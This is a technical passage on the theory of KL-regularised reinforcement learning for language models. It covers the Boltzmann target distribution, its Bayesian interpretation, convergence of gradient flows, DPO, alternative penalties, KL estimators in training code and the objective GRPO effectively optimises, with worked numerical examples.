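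Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Their argument is modelled on the double dissociation in neuropsychology, where researchers show that two abilities are separate by finding some patients who have lost only the first and others who have lost only the second. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes the model collapse onto a few outputs. Khalifa and colleagues' method minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. Its objective is an average over the target's responses, so it is not an expected reward under the policy. Korbak and colleagues conclude that divergence minimisation accounts for the success of the penalised objective.

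The second half of the argument shows that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The first half counts collapse as a failure, which makes sense only if we want a range of outputs. Both successful methods also keep the model fairly close to a pretrained one, so they might work because the model changes little, which would explain their success just as well as a particular target.

Readers of an online version of the paper raised both points. One argued that a system should often converge on the single output that looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly instead of relying on closeness to web text. Another predicted that, as long as fine-tuning changes models only a little, any method that raises reward reasonably well and controls how far the policy moves could work in practice. A carefully tuned version of proximal policy optimization, a common training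 algorithm that limits the size of each update, might need no KL term in the reward. The response from the paper's side was that such methods penalise divergence implicitly and so still update a prior. That is a weaker claim than the original, because a limit on each step does not by itself determine where the policy ends up, so there may be no posterior to write down.

Some defended the interpretation, arguing that the original distribution is valuable in itself to someone who wants a model that predicts text accurately, and that fine-tuning should select some conditional version of it. Others thought the penalty was worth keeping because human feedback may never be reliable enough to optimise without restraint. By the end, the disagreement was largely about whether to see the model as a decision-maker or as a model of text.

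### Is the reward really evidence?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, we observe data, and each hypothesis assigns those data a probability. Here, nobody observes the event O = 1. A reward model does learn from data, namely people's choices between responses, but those choices are evidence about the reward model's parameters. The response being scored is not a hypothesis that explains those choices.

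The Bayesian interpretation is literal in some cases. Suppose c(y) is the probability that a reader would find response y inoffensive, and the reward is ln c(y). At β = 1, the target is then exactly the reference model's distribution over responses, conditioned on the reader finding the response inoffensive. Most rewards have no such meaning. If a reward has no upper limit, subtracting a constant cannot turn its exponential into a probability. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls the likelihood reading informal in that case.

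The penalty strength β also complicates the Bayesian interpretation. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises each likelihood to the tenth power, as ten independent pieces of identical evidence would. Developers can therefore sharpen the posterior by changing a setting, without the additional data a statistician would need.

Hahami and colleagues show that if the reward is uncertain, taking the Bayesian reading literally means averaging the likelihood over the possible rewards, which gives an effective reward of β ln E[exp(r/β)]. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. Suppose that C's reward in the example has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1 its effective reward is 1.5, and its target probability rises from 0.195 to 0.285. Developers who worry about errors in the reward usually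 want uncertainty to lower the effective reward instead. Hahami and colleagues get this result by adding an assumption that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, that an adversary can shift the reward's distribution subject to a KL penalty. The effective reward is then μ − σ²/(2β), and C's probability falls to 0.128.

Conditioning on a requirement is also a different update from reweighting by an exponential. If acceptable responses are those with a reward of at least 1, conditioning removes A and gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Reweighting with a reward of 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for A still leaves A with a probability of 0.27 at β = 1. As β shrinks, the reweighted distribution approaches the conditioned one, and at β = 0.1 A's probability is about 1 in 22,000. But with the original graded rewards, shrinking β leads to a policy that always answers D. The formula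 reproduces conditioning exactly only if unacceptable responses have a reward of minus infinity.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* criticises control as inference more broadly. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to consider what it will learn from its actions. The popular approximation handles this poorly, so it can do badly even on very basic problems, though a small modification restores good performance. The criticism applies less to the target distribution, which assumes a known reward for every response, than to treating every learning problem as this kind of inference.

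### The generalised-Bayes answer

Work from 2026 mostly no longer claims that the reward is a true likelihood. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the target a Gibbs posterior. In generalised Bayesian inference, a loss or a reward can replace the log-likelihood, and the user chooses how strongly to weight it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also constructs a Gibbs posterior from rewards, but over a policy's parameters. Bayes' rule does not apply there directly because the likelihood of the recorded experience is defined only for the parameters that produced it.

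Treating the result as a Gibbs posterior answers the objections about observed data and β. But while an ordinary posterior follows from the rules of probability, a Gibbs posterior is justified as the best compromise between reward and divergence from the prior, which is the fine-tuning theorem again. The Bayesian vocabulary therefore gives no independent reason to choose that compromise.

The Bayesian interpretation lets researchers borrow methods for approximating posteriors, and it separates errors in the target distribution from errors in training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain a pattern that Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in 2022, in which expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The Boltzmann formula alone explains part of this pattern. If the reference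 model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the target's expected reward is σ²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this relation compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured policies partway through training.

Calling the target a posterior doesn't make it the right target. In two studies cited by Korbak and colleagues, people who compared the same texts agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, so there may be no single set of preferences for the reward to represent. And if a true answer and a persuasive false one get the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the posterior as in the reference model, for any β.

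## Does training actually reach the target distribution?

The proofs identify the best policy without involving any training algorithm. Training starts from a model, usually the reference model, and changes its parameters in small steps. Those steps might not lead to π*, or the developers might stop training before it gets there.

### The direction of each step

The gap identity, J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*), settles the direction. J(π*) does not depend on the policy, so differentiating both sides with respect to the model's parameters gives

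∇J(π) = −β ∇KL(π‖π*)

Every step that increases the penalised objective therefore reduces the policy's reverse KL divergence from the target, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). The training code needs only the rewards of responses sampled from the policy and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them, so it never has to compute π* or Z.

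Training can move in the right direction and still not reach the target distribution. J is concave in the probabilities, so any local maximum there is also the global maximum, but J is generally not concave in a neural network's parameters.

### An exactly solvable case

Suppose that training could adjust the probability of every response separately, using exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Suppose also that it followed the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes instead of how far the parameters move. Mathematicians call the resulting path a Fisher-Rao gradient flow. Along it, the log-probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its adjusted reward minus the policy's average adjusted reward:

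d/dt ln π_t(y) = R_t(y) − E[R_t], where R_t(y) = r(y) − β ln(π_t(y) / π_ref(y))

All adjusted rewards are equal at the target distribution, so the flow stops there.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* solves this equation for a run that starts at the reference model. Let u be the log-ratio ln(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)). Then

du/dt = r(y) − βu − (a term that is the same for every response)

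The common term only keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Apart from it, u approaches r/β in the way that a hot drink approaches room temperature, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each unit of time. Since u starts at zero,

ln(π_t(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) × (1 − exp(−βt))/β + constant

Every policy on the path is thus a Boltzmann distribution relative to the reference model, with temperature β/(1 − exp(−βt)). The temperature is infinite at the start and falls towards β. For the four responses at β = 1, the path looks like this:

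| Time | Temperature | A | B | C | D | Shortfall in objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.188 |
| 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.0005 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0 |

### Early stopping and training without a penalty

Stopping this ideal run early has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. For example, with β = 1, stopping at time 0.69 gives the exact optimum for β = 2.

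Stopping training early can replace the penalty. As β shrinks to zero, (1 − exp(−βt))/β approaches t, so the policy at time t is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)). *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çayci and Montúfar, 2024) shows more generally that, without a penalty, the policy at time t is the exact solution of the penalised problem with strength 1/t. An unpenalised run on the four responses reaches the β = 1 target at time 1, then keeps shifting probability towards D, which it answers 99.96% of the time by time 10.

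Müller and colleagues show that if several responses tie for the highest reward, the unpenalised flow ends at the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point among those that score best. For example, if B, C and D have a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0, the flow ends at the reference model conditioned on the response being B, C or D.

This partly supports the readers of Korbak and colleagues who expected that a method would not need a KL term if it controlled how far the policy moved. On this path, each stopping time corresponds to a particular posterior, just as each value of β does. But the equivalence depends on using the natural gradient and treating every response separately.

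### Proved rates of convergence

Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2023), in *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropy-Regularised Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, prove that the flow converges exponentially fast. Their theorem covers endless sequences of decisions, in which later rewards count for less, and allows infinitely many states and actions. For a single choice of response, starting from the reference model, their bound reduces to

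J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ β KL(π*‖π_ref) / (exp(βt) − 1)

In the example, the bound at time 3 is 0.010, about twenty times the actual shortfall. The proof assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and freedom to choose any policy.

The time needed to close a given fraction of the distance is proportional to 1/β, so a run with β = 0.01 needs a hundred times as long as one with β = 1. Weakening the penalty makes the target more concentrated and slower to reach. With no penalty, the bound shrinks only as 1/t. Müller and colleagues show that the unpenalised flow speeds up again near the best reward, where it converges exponentially at a rate that depends on the geometry of the problem. For a single prompt, that rate is the difference between the highest reward and the next highest.

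Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. Kerimkulov and colleagues show that an inexact gradient adds an error term to the bound but leaves the exponential part in place. Many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch prove convergence for this case in *Convergence of an Actor-Critic Gradient Flow for Entropy Regularised MDPs* (2025), under the further conditions that the critic can represent the true values for every policy and learns faster than the policy changes.

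The result doesn't require infinitely small steps either. Mirror descent, the discrete version of the flow, multiplies each probability by exp(ηR(y)), where η is the step size and R(y) is the adjusted reward, and then rescales. At the reference model, the adjusted reward equals the reward, so one step from there with η = 1/β reaches the target distribution exactly. This is impractical because each step updates every possible response, and there may be more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

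### Departures from the ideal case

Training software usually follows some version of the plain gradient, which depends on how the model is built. Suppose that a policy has one adjustable score for each response and that the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The natural gradient changes each score by the response's advantage, its adjusted reward minus the average. The plain gradient multiplies that advantage by the response's probability. At the start of the run on the four responses, the rates of change are:

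| Response | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.55 | −0.275 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.068 |
| D | 1.45 | 0.073 |

Under the plain gradient, B's score rises almost twice as fast as D's and twice as fast as C's, even though B and C have equal rewards. B is exactly twice as probable as C in every Boltzmann distribution on the ideal path, but this run does not keep that ratio. If developers stop it early, the policy is not the optimum for any value of β. The target is still the only resting point at which every response has a positive probability. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Müller and colleagues class as a variant of the natural gradient method, should stay closer to the ideal path than the plain gradient does.

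A neural network also can't set each probability separately. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate two extremes of flexibility with small simulations. When they fit a single bell curve to a target with several peaks by minimising the reverse KL divergence, the curve settles on one peak. The fit recovers all the peaks when they let the probability of each outcome vary freely. A large language model's flexibility lies somewhere between these extremes.

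Sampling also makes the target harder to reach, because real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses, often a small group for each prompt. In the example, a group of eight responses from the reference model contains no D about 66% of the time, even though the ideal flow raises D fastest. A response with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing at all in a million samples. If it never appears, its reward cannot affect the run, however large its probability under π*.

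PPO and related methods also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value under the model that generated the sample, clipping removes the gradient that would move it further in that direction. This steadies training, but the updates no longer follow the gradient of J. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* cites work by Park and colleagues in which clipping changed a policy's entropy and could reduce it even when the rewards were random. Random rewards favour no response on average, so the target distribution is the reference model itself, and any systematic loss of entropy comes from the algorithm. Errors in estimating the KL penalty can also distort the gradient.

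Finally, the target may move during training, because some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If every round reached its own target exactly, each would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so T rounds at strength β would give the same result as one round at strength β/T. Anyone who took β from the settings file and ignored these replacements would then overestimate the temperature by a factor of T.

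### What accuracy reveals about the distance

With a verifiable reward, the ideal path is especially simple. All correct responses gain probability by the same factor, and all wrong ones lose it by the same factor, so only the total probability of a correct response changes. If we call this total the accuracy, a, and its value under the target a*, then *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* proves that

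KL(π*‖π_t) = a* ln(a*/a) + (1 − a*) ln((1 − a*)/(1 − a))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions (biased coins). The theorem is about the forward KL divergence, but the same reasoning gives a version for the reverse divergence, with a and a* exchanged. The shortfall in the objective is β times the reverse divergence.

If B, C and D again count as correct and β = 1, the reference model's accuracy is 0.50 and the target's is 0.73. A policy on the path with an accuracy of 0.60 has a reverse divergence of 0.04 nats from the target.

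The equation depends on the policy having stayed on the path. A policy that answers D 60% of the time and A 40% of the time also has an accuracy of 0.60, but its divergence from the target is 1.42 nats because it never answers B or C. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that, in general, the divergence over complete responses equals the divergence over groups of responses plus a non-negative amount for differences within the groups. Accuracy therefore gives a minimum divergence from the target but no maximum.

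At the small values of β commonly used, even the minimum divergence from the target can be large. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time, the trained policy solves it 50% of the time, and β = 0.01. The target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(100), so it almost never fails. The trained policy is then at least about 49 nats away from it. With a penalty this weak, a model that still makes visible mistakes on a problem its reference model can solve is far from the target distribution for that problem.

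### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of training on human preferences without a separate reward model, aims at the same target. It also needs no sampling from the policy during training. It starts from the earlier formula for the reward, r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The term β ln Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

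P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β ln(π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)) )

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and maximizes the probability of the recorded choices. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios of D and B under the target are 1.262 and 0.262, a difference of 1, so people should prefer D to B 73% of the time. If people's choices follow the preference model and unlimited data cover every pair of responses, the target distribution fits the choices better than any other policy.

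Finite data can undo the penalty. Suppose the data contain a single comparison between B and D, which D won. Increasing the gap between their log-ratios always improves the fit, so the best-fitting policy never answers B. This happens at every value of β, because β only converts differences in reward into differences in log-probability, and the best fit to these data has an infinite difference in reward. More comparisons make this less likely, but D would still win three out of three 39% of the time and ten out of ten 4% of the time. With a fixed reward, by contrast, the penalised objective keeps B's probability at 0.390 however long training lasts.

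In practice, the ratios stay finite because a DPO run stops after a finite time and its network's parameters affect many responses at once. But early stopping and the network's structure then partly determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, which β should control. When one response always wins a comparison, a separate reward model can also keep widening the reward gap without limit, but its developers can limit that gap before they train the policy, so that β applies to a finite reward.

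DPO also places no direct constraint on responses that are missing from the comparison data. If the data cover only B and D, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Under the target, that ratio is about 0.45 to 1 in favour of B. A policy that answers C 90% of the time and divides the rest between B and D in that ratio fits the data as well as π* does.

### Fitting the target from stored responses

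Several methods from 2026 also train toward the target distribution using responses that the current policy did not generate, but they use rewards instead of comparisons. Being able to use such responses matters in large training systems, where the policy may have changed many times by the time a generated response is used for training.

Zhang and Zhang designed Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization, the method that penalises unequal adjusted rewards, for this situation. Equality of the adjusted rewards is a property of the target, so one can test it on responses from any source that covers the possible outputs. With stored responses, the loss no longer equals the shortfall in the objective, but the shortfall is at most C times the loss. To find C, divide the policy's probability of each response by the probability under the model that generated the data, and take the largest ratio. This can be a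 weak guarantee for long responses. If the policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more probable than that model did, C is at least about 21,000.

Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates with β = 0.01. They compared their method, Gibbs-Gap, with AGRO, which minimises the variance of the same adjusted rewards, and with GRPO, a widely used method that compares each response's reward with those of others in its group. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 46.58% for Gibbs-Gap, 45.07% for AGRO and 42.64% for GRPO. When they collected new responses every 128 updates instead of every 8, Gibbs-Gap stayed at about 46%, while AGRO lost 4.2 points and GRPO fell to 39.02%. When they trained on a fixed pool of stored responses, Gibbs-Gap's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 33% to 60% in 240 updates, then declined as the policy moved further from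 the model that had generated the pool.

These results depended on replacing the reference model every 160 updates. With a fixed reference model, Gibbs-Gap reached only 32.96%. Replacing the reference would have lowered the temperature from 0.01 to 0.0002 over fifty rounds if each round had reached its target, but the fixed target at 0.01 already has almost perfect accuracy on any problem that the reference model has a realistic chance of solving. Difficulty in reaching the target therefore explains the poor result with a fixed reference better than the target itself does. Zhang and Zhang suggest that replacing the reference keeps the comparison local to the current stage of training.

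The other approach is to minimise the forward KL divergence by supervised training on the reference model's responses, weighted by exp(r/β) as described earlier. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights and selects which stored responses and tokens to train on. The reference model produces every correct response less often than the target distribution does, and every wrong one more often. A token in a correct response can be much too rare only if the reference model gives it a low probability. *GIST* therefore trains on the less probable tokens of correct responses and the more probable tokens of wrong ones.

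For each prompt, the method keeps four correct responses sampled at the ordinary temperature and four wrong ones sampled at a low temperature, which favours the model's most typical mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 40.86% to 45.79%. Training on all the candidate responses gave 43.82% and used more tokens; the method used 66.6% fewer. For each of three models, the method's average score over three benchmarks was 1.26 to 2.55 points higher than that from training on all candidates.

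Huang and colleagues do not measure how close the trained models came to π*, and they note that their loss only approximates the forward divergence because they select responses and tokens. At their setting of β = 0.1, a wrong response has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a correct response to the same prompt, so the weighted runs are very close to supervised training on correct answers.

### Measured distances

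Measuring a policy's distance from the target directly requires the partition function Z. By the gap identity, the reverse KL divergence from the target is ln Z − J(π)/β, and we can estimate J from the policy's own responses. Without ln Z, we can use J to rank policies that share a target, as in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, but not to measure how far any of them is from it.

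*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) supplied the missing part by bounding ln Z from both sides. In the simplest version, the average of r/β over the reference model's responses is a lower bound, and its average over the target's responses is an upper bound. In the example at β = 1, these bounds are 0.55 and 0.94, and the true value is 0.738. Drawing two responses at a time and taking the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) within each pair tightens the lower bound to 0.63. If one response in each pair comes from the target, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.85. Larger groups tighten both bounds further, and sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method, makes the bounds more efficient.

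The upper bound needs at least one exact sample from the target, which is available only for some problems. With enough exact samples, one can also estimate the forward divergence. The 2024 work recommends doing this for policies trained with PPO, because the forward divergence is large when a policy no longer produces some of the target's responses, while the reverse divergence may barely increase.

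Training can reach the target when the space of outputs is small. GX-Chen and colleagues optimised policies for a problem with two good outcomes, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with a reward of 0.75 but a higher reference probability. The formula predicts that the preferred outcome changes at β = 0.132, and in the trained policies it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* ran a similar test on a language model, Qwen3.5-9B. In one task, the model chose which of several safety tests to run next. In the other, it chose the next checkpoint in an audit of a physics solution. Each choice had seven or four valid options, so the researchers could estimate the whole distribution by drawing 4,096 samples from each starting state. They trained the model for eight rounds and refreshed the reference model after each, which gives a nominal temperature of 0.375/m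 after m rounds.

To find the actual temperature, they used a property of Boltzmann distributions that share a base measure and reward. The sum of the KL divergences between two such distributions, one in each direction, equals the difference in their inverse temperatures times the difference in their average rewards. (For the reference model and the β = 1 target in the four-response example, both sides are 0.388.) The fitted temperatures were 3.04 times the nominal value in the first task and 3.45 times in the second. After eight rounds, the policies therefore corresponded to temperatures of about 0.14 and 0.16 instead of the nominal 0.047.

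The researchers attribute the difference to the limited numbers of updates and samples in each round. When they repeated the first task with stronger penalties, the factor came close to 1 for β of 1.5 or more. The ideal flow behaves similarly, because it approaches its target faster when the penalty is stronger. A round just long enough to give a factor of 3.04 at β = 0.375 would give about 1.25 at β = 1.5 and 1.04 at β = 3.

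A higher temperature explained only part of the change. With one fitted factor for each task, the formula's predicted changes in probability had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured changes in the first task and 0.89 in the second. About 42% of the variance in the first task was therefore unexplained, so its trained policies resembled a hotter Boltzmann distribution but did not match one exactly. Both tasks also involved choosing among a handful of options, whereas free text has far more possible responses, most of which never appear in training.

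## What happens with a different penalty, or none?

The exponential in the target distribution comes from the reverse KL divergence, and a different penalty produces an optimal distribution with a different form. This matters in practice because some widely used training code applies a different penalty from the one its developers intended.

### A forward KL penalty

With the forward KL divergence as the penalty, the objective becomes

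E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π)

Only one part of this penalty depends on the policy, and it contributes β Σ π_ref(y) ln π(y) to the objective. The marginal value of a response is therefore r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum it must equal the same constant, Λ, for every response, which gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one value of Λ above the highest reward makes the probabilities add up to one. Λ has no general formula, but binary search can find it quickly. Multiplying both sides by Λ − r(y) and summing over the responses shows that Λ equals the policy's expected reward plus β. In the four-response example, Λ is about 2.135 at β = 1.

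| Response | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.00000002 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.390 | 0.264 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.177 | 0.369 | 0.9996 | 0.930 |

At β = 1, the forward penalty makes D twice as probable as the reverse penalty does. The forward penalty's marginal penalty on a response is −β π_ref(y)/π(y), which levels off near zero as the response becomes common, whereas the logarithm in the reverse penalty's marginal term keeps growing. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves more probability on A, the worst response, than the reverse penalty does. Under the forward penalty, the probability of a low-reward response falls roughly in proportion to β, not exponentially, so A still appears once in 40 responses.

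The forward penalty also doesn't penalise responses that the reference model never produces. Suppose a fifth response had a reward of 3 and a reference probability of zero. Its probability would stay at zero under the reverse penalty, but would be 0.56 under the forward penalty at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that maximising the forward-penalty objective is not the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from some fixed target, so the equivalence between reward maximisation and distribution matching doesn't extend to the forward penalty.

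### Other divergences

Both optima are cases of the f-divergence formula given earlier, π(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β). The forward KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = −ln u, whose derivative is −1/u. Dai and Du describe a family of divergences, indexed by a number α, that contains both. Its optimum is a power law:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × [1 + (α − 1)(r(y)/β − c)]^(1/(α − 1))

Here c makes the probabilities add up to one. For α above 1, any negative value in the square brackets counts as zero. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential, and at α = 0 it gives the forward-KL optimum.

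At α = 2 the penalty is half the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference model. This makes the ratio π/π_ref linear in the reward. At β = 1 the ratios for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.45, 1.45 and 2.45, so D's probability is only 0.12. Once β falls to 0.55, A's probability is exactly zero, which never happens under either KL penalty.

### An entropy bonus

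Some methods drop the reference model and reward the policy for its entropy instead. For N possible responses, H(π) = ln N − KL(π‖uniform), so an entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. With a bonus of strength η, the optimum is the plain Boltzmann distribution, proportional to exp(r(y)/η). At η = 1, this distribution gives D a probability of 0.53 and A only 0.07, because D no longer starts out rare. GX-Chen and colleagues solve the case with both terms, where the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η)). Adding the bonus therefore flattens the reference model's distribution and weakens the effect of the reward.

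A uniform base measure is a poor starting point for text because nearly all token sequences are gibberish. If incoherent sequences outnumber coherent ones by 10⁵⁰ to one, the coherent ones need about 115η more reward to make up even half of the output.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters against a learned reward, and a language model judged the results against reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL-penalised runs worked well, but the runs with an entropy bonus soon over-optimised the learned reward, whatever the size of the bonus. At a learning rate ten times lower, the smallest model stayed stable and improved on its starting point, with or without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised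 at every setting and never beat its starting point.

They attribute the difference to the KL penalty growing as the policy drifts from the reference model, while the entropy term rewards a response more as it becomes less probable, with nothing to bring the policy back. Limiting each update more tightly did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training penalised entropy, prevented the failure in the smallest model but not in the larger one. Each configuration ran only once, so the differences between model sizes may be partly chance. The experiments also divided the entropy term by response length, to stop the policy from earning the bonus with longer text. This makes the effective temperature depend on length, so the runs did not exactly test the plain Boltzmann optimum.

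The entropy objective does have a successful counterpart for training on stored comparisons: SimPO, which is related to DPO but uses no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO follows from the entropy objective in the same way that DPO follows from the KL-penalised objective, except that SimPO also adds length normalisation and a fixed margin between preferred and rejected responses for practical reasons. They suggest that the margin and the fixed data partly make up for the missing reference model.

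### How training code estimates the penalty

Training code estimates the KL divergence from the policy's own samples. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response. The three common estimates are:

- K1 = −ln ρ
- K2 = ½(ln ρ)²
- K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

For the target distribution at β = 1, they take these values:

| Response | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.74 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| B or C | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
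| D | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Average over the policy | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.199 |

K1 and K3 average to the true KL divergence, while K2's average is slightly off. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1.

A good estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong training signal. Changing the policy alters the average in two ways, by changing how often each response appears and by changing the estimate's value for each response. If developers put the estimate in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number, so the update captures only the first effect. If they put it in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate itself and captures only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what several of these choices minimise, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues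 (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of them on language models:

| Estimate and placement | What the penalty reduces, on average | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | Reverse KL | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
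| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

K1 in the loss fails because the reference model's probability does not depend on the parameters being trained, so its gradient is zero. The remaining gradient averages to zero and only adds noise. K3 in the reward is worse because it introduces the forward divergence with the wrong sign. That divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response approaches zero, so the policy can raise its score indefinitely by abandoning a response.

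Using k3 in the loss gives a penalty that works but changes the optimum. In small simulations by Tang and Munos, policies trained this way converged to β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) instead of π*. This formula is exact when the policy makes a single choice. Most code applies the estimate token by token, which ignores how early tokens affect later penalties. For long texts, the update is then not the gradient of any standard divergence between complete responses, so the formula is only a guide.

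Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems to see whether this matters. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. Both settings used the same β, but the same β does not restrain a model equally under different divergences. The K3 runs stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, and runs with smaller β scored higher in both settings, so part of K1's advantage may come from a weaker penalty.

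The same experiments give mixed support for using any penalty. On a code-reasoning task, training with no penalty did best. But when the responses came from policies several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, and either of the two stable settings prevented this.

### What GRPO optimises

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that compares responses to the same prompt, changes the objective twice. It places K3 in the loss, and it divides each response's reward, after subtracting the group's average, by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for its stationary policies, those that a further update would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping and treat each response as a single choice. For large groups, the stationary policy satisfies

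π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − E_π[r]) / (βσ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's own rewards. This is the forward-KL optimum with βσ in place of β. As the policy becomes more consistent, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens with it.

In the example at β = 1, σ settles at about 0.76. The stationary probabilities are 0.18 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.50 for D, so the method produces D almost three times as often as the target distribution does.

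Suppose the reward is verifiable, the reference model answers correctly half the time, and β = 1. The target distribution's accuracy is 0.73, and a forward KL penalty without normalisation gives 0.71. GRPO gives 0.85 with large groups and 0.71 with groups of two. At smaller values of β, the reference model hardly affects GRPO's accuracy. Vojnovic and Yun show that for large groups the accuracy is at least 1/(1 + β²), as long as the correct answer had any nonzero probability at the start. At β = 0.04, a default setting in a popular training library, this is 99.8%. If the reference probability of a correct answer is 10⁻¹⁵, the target distribution at the same β still gives it a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Real training would never sample such an answer, so this difference between the objectives would not show up in practice.

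*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes repeated rounds of the method, each starting from the previous round's optimum. Under mild assumptions, the success rate converges to a fixed value that is always higher than the reference model's.

Normalising rewards changes the objective even without a penalty. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO approximately maximises the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The plain policy gradient maximises the average of p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small gain in accuracy counts about five times as much on a prompt the model solves 1% or 99% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either objective. If the policy is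 flexible enough to solve every prompt, the same solution maximises both.

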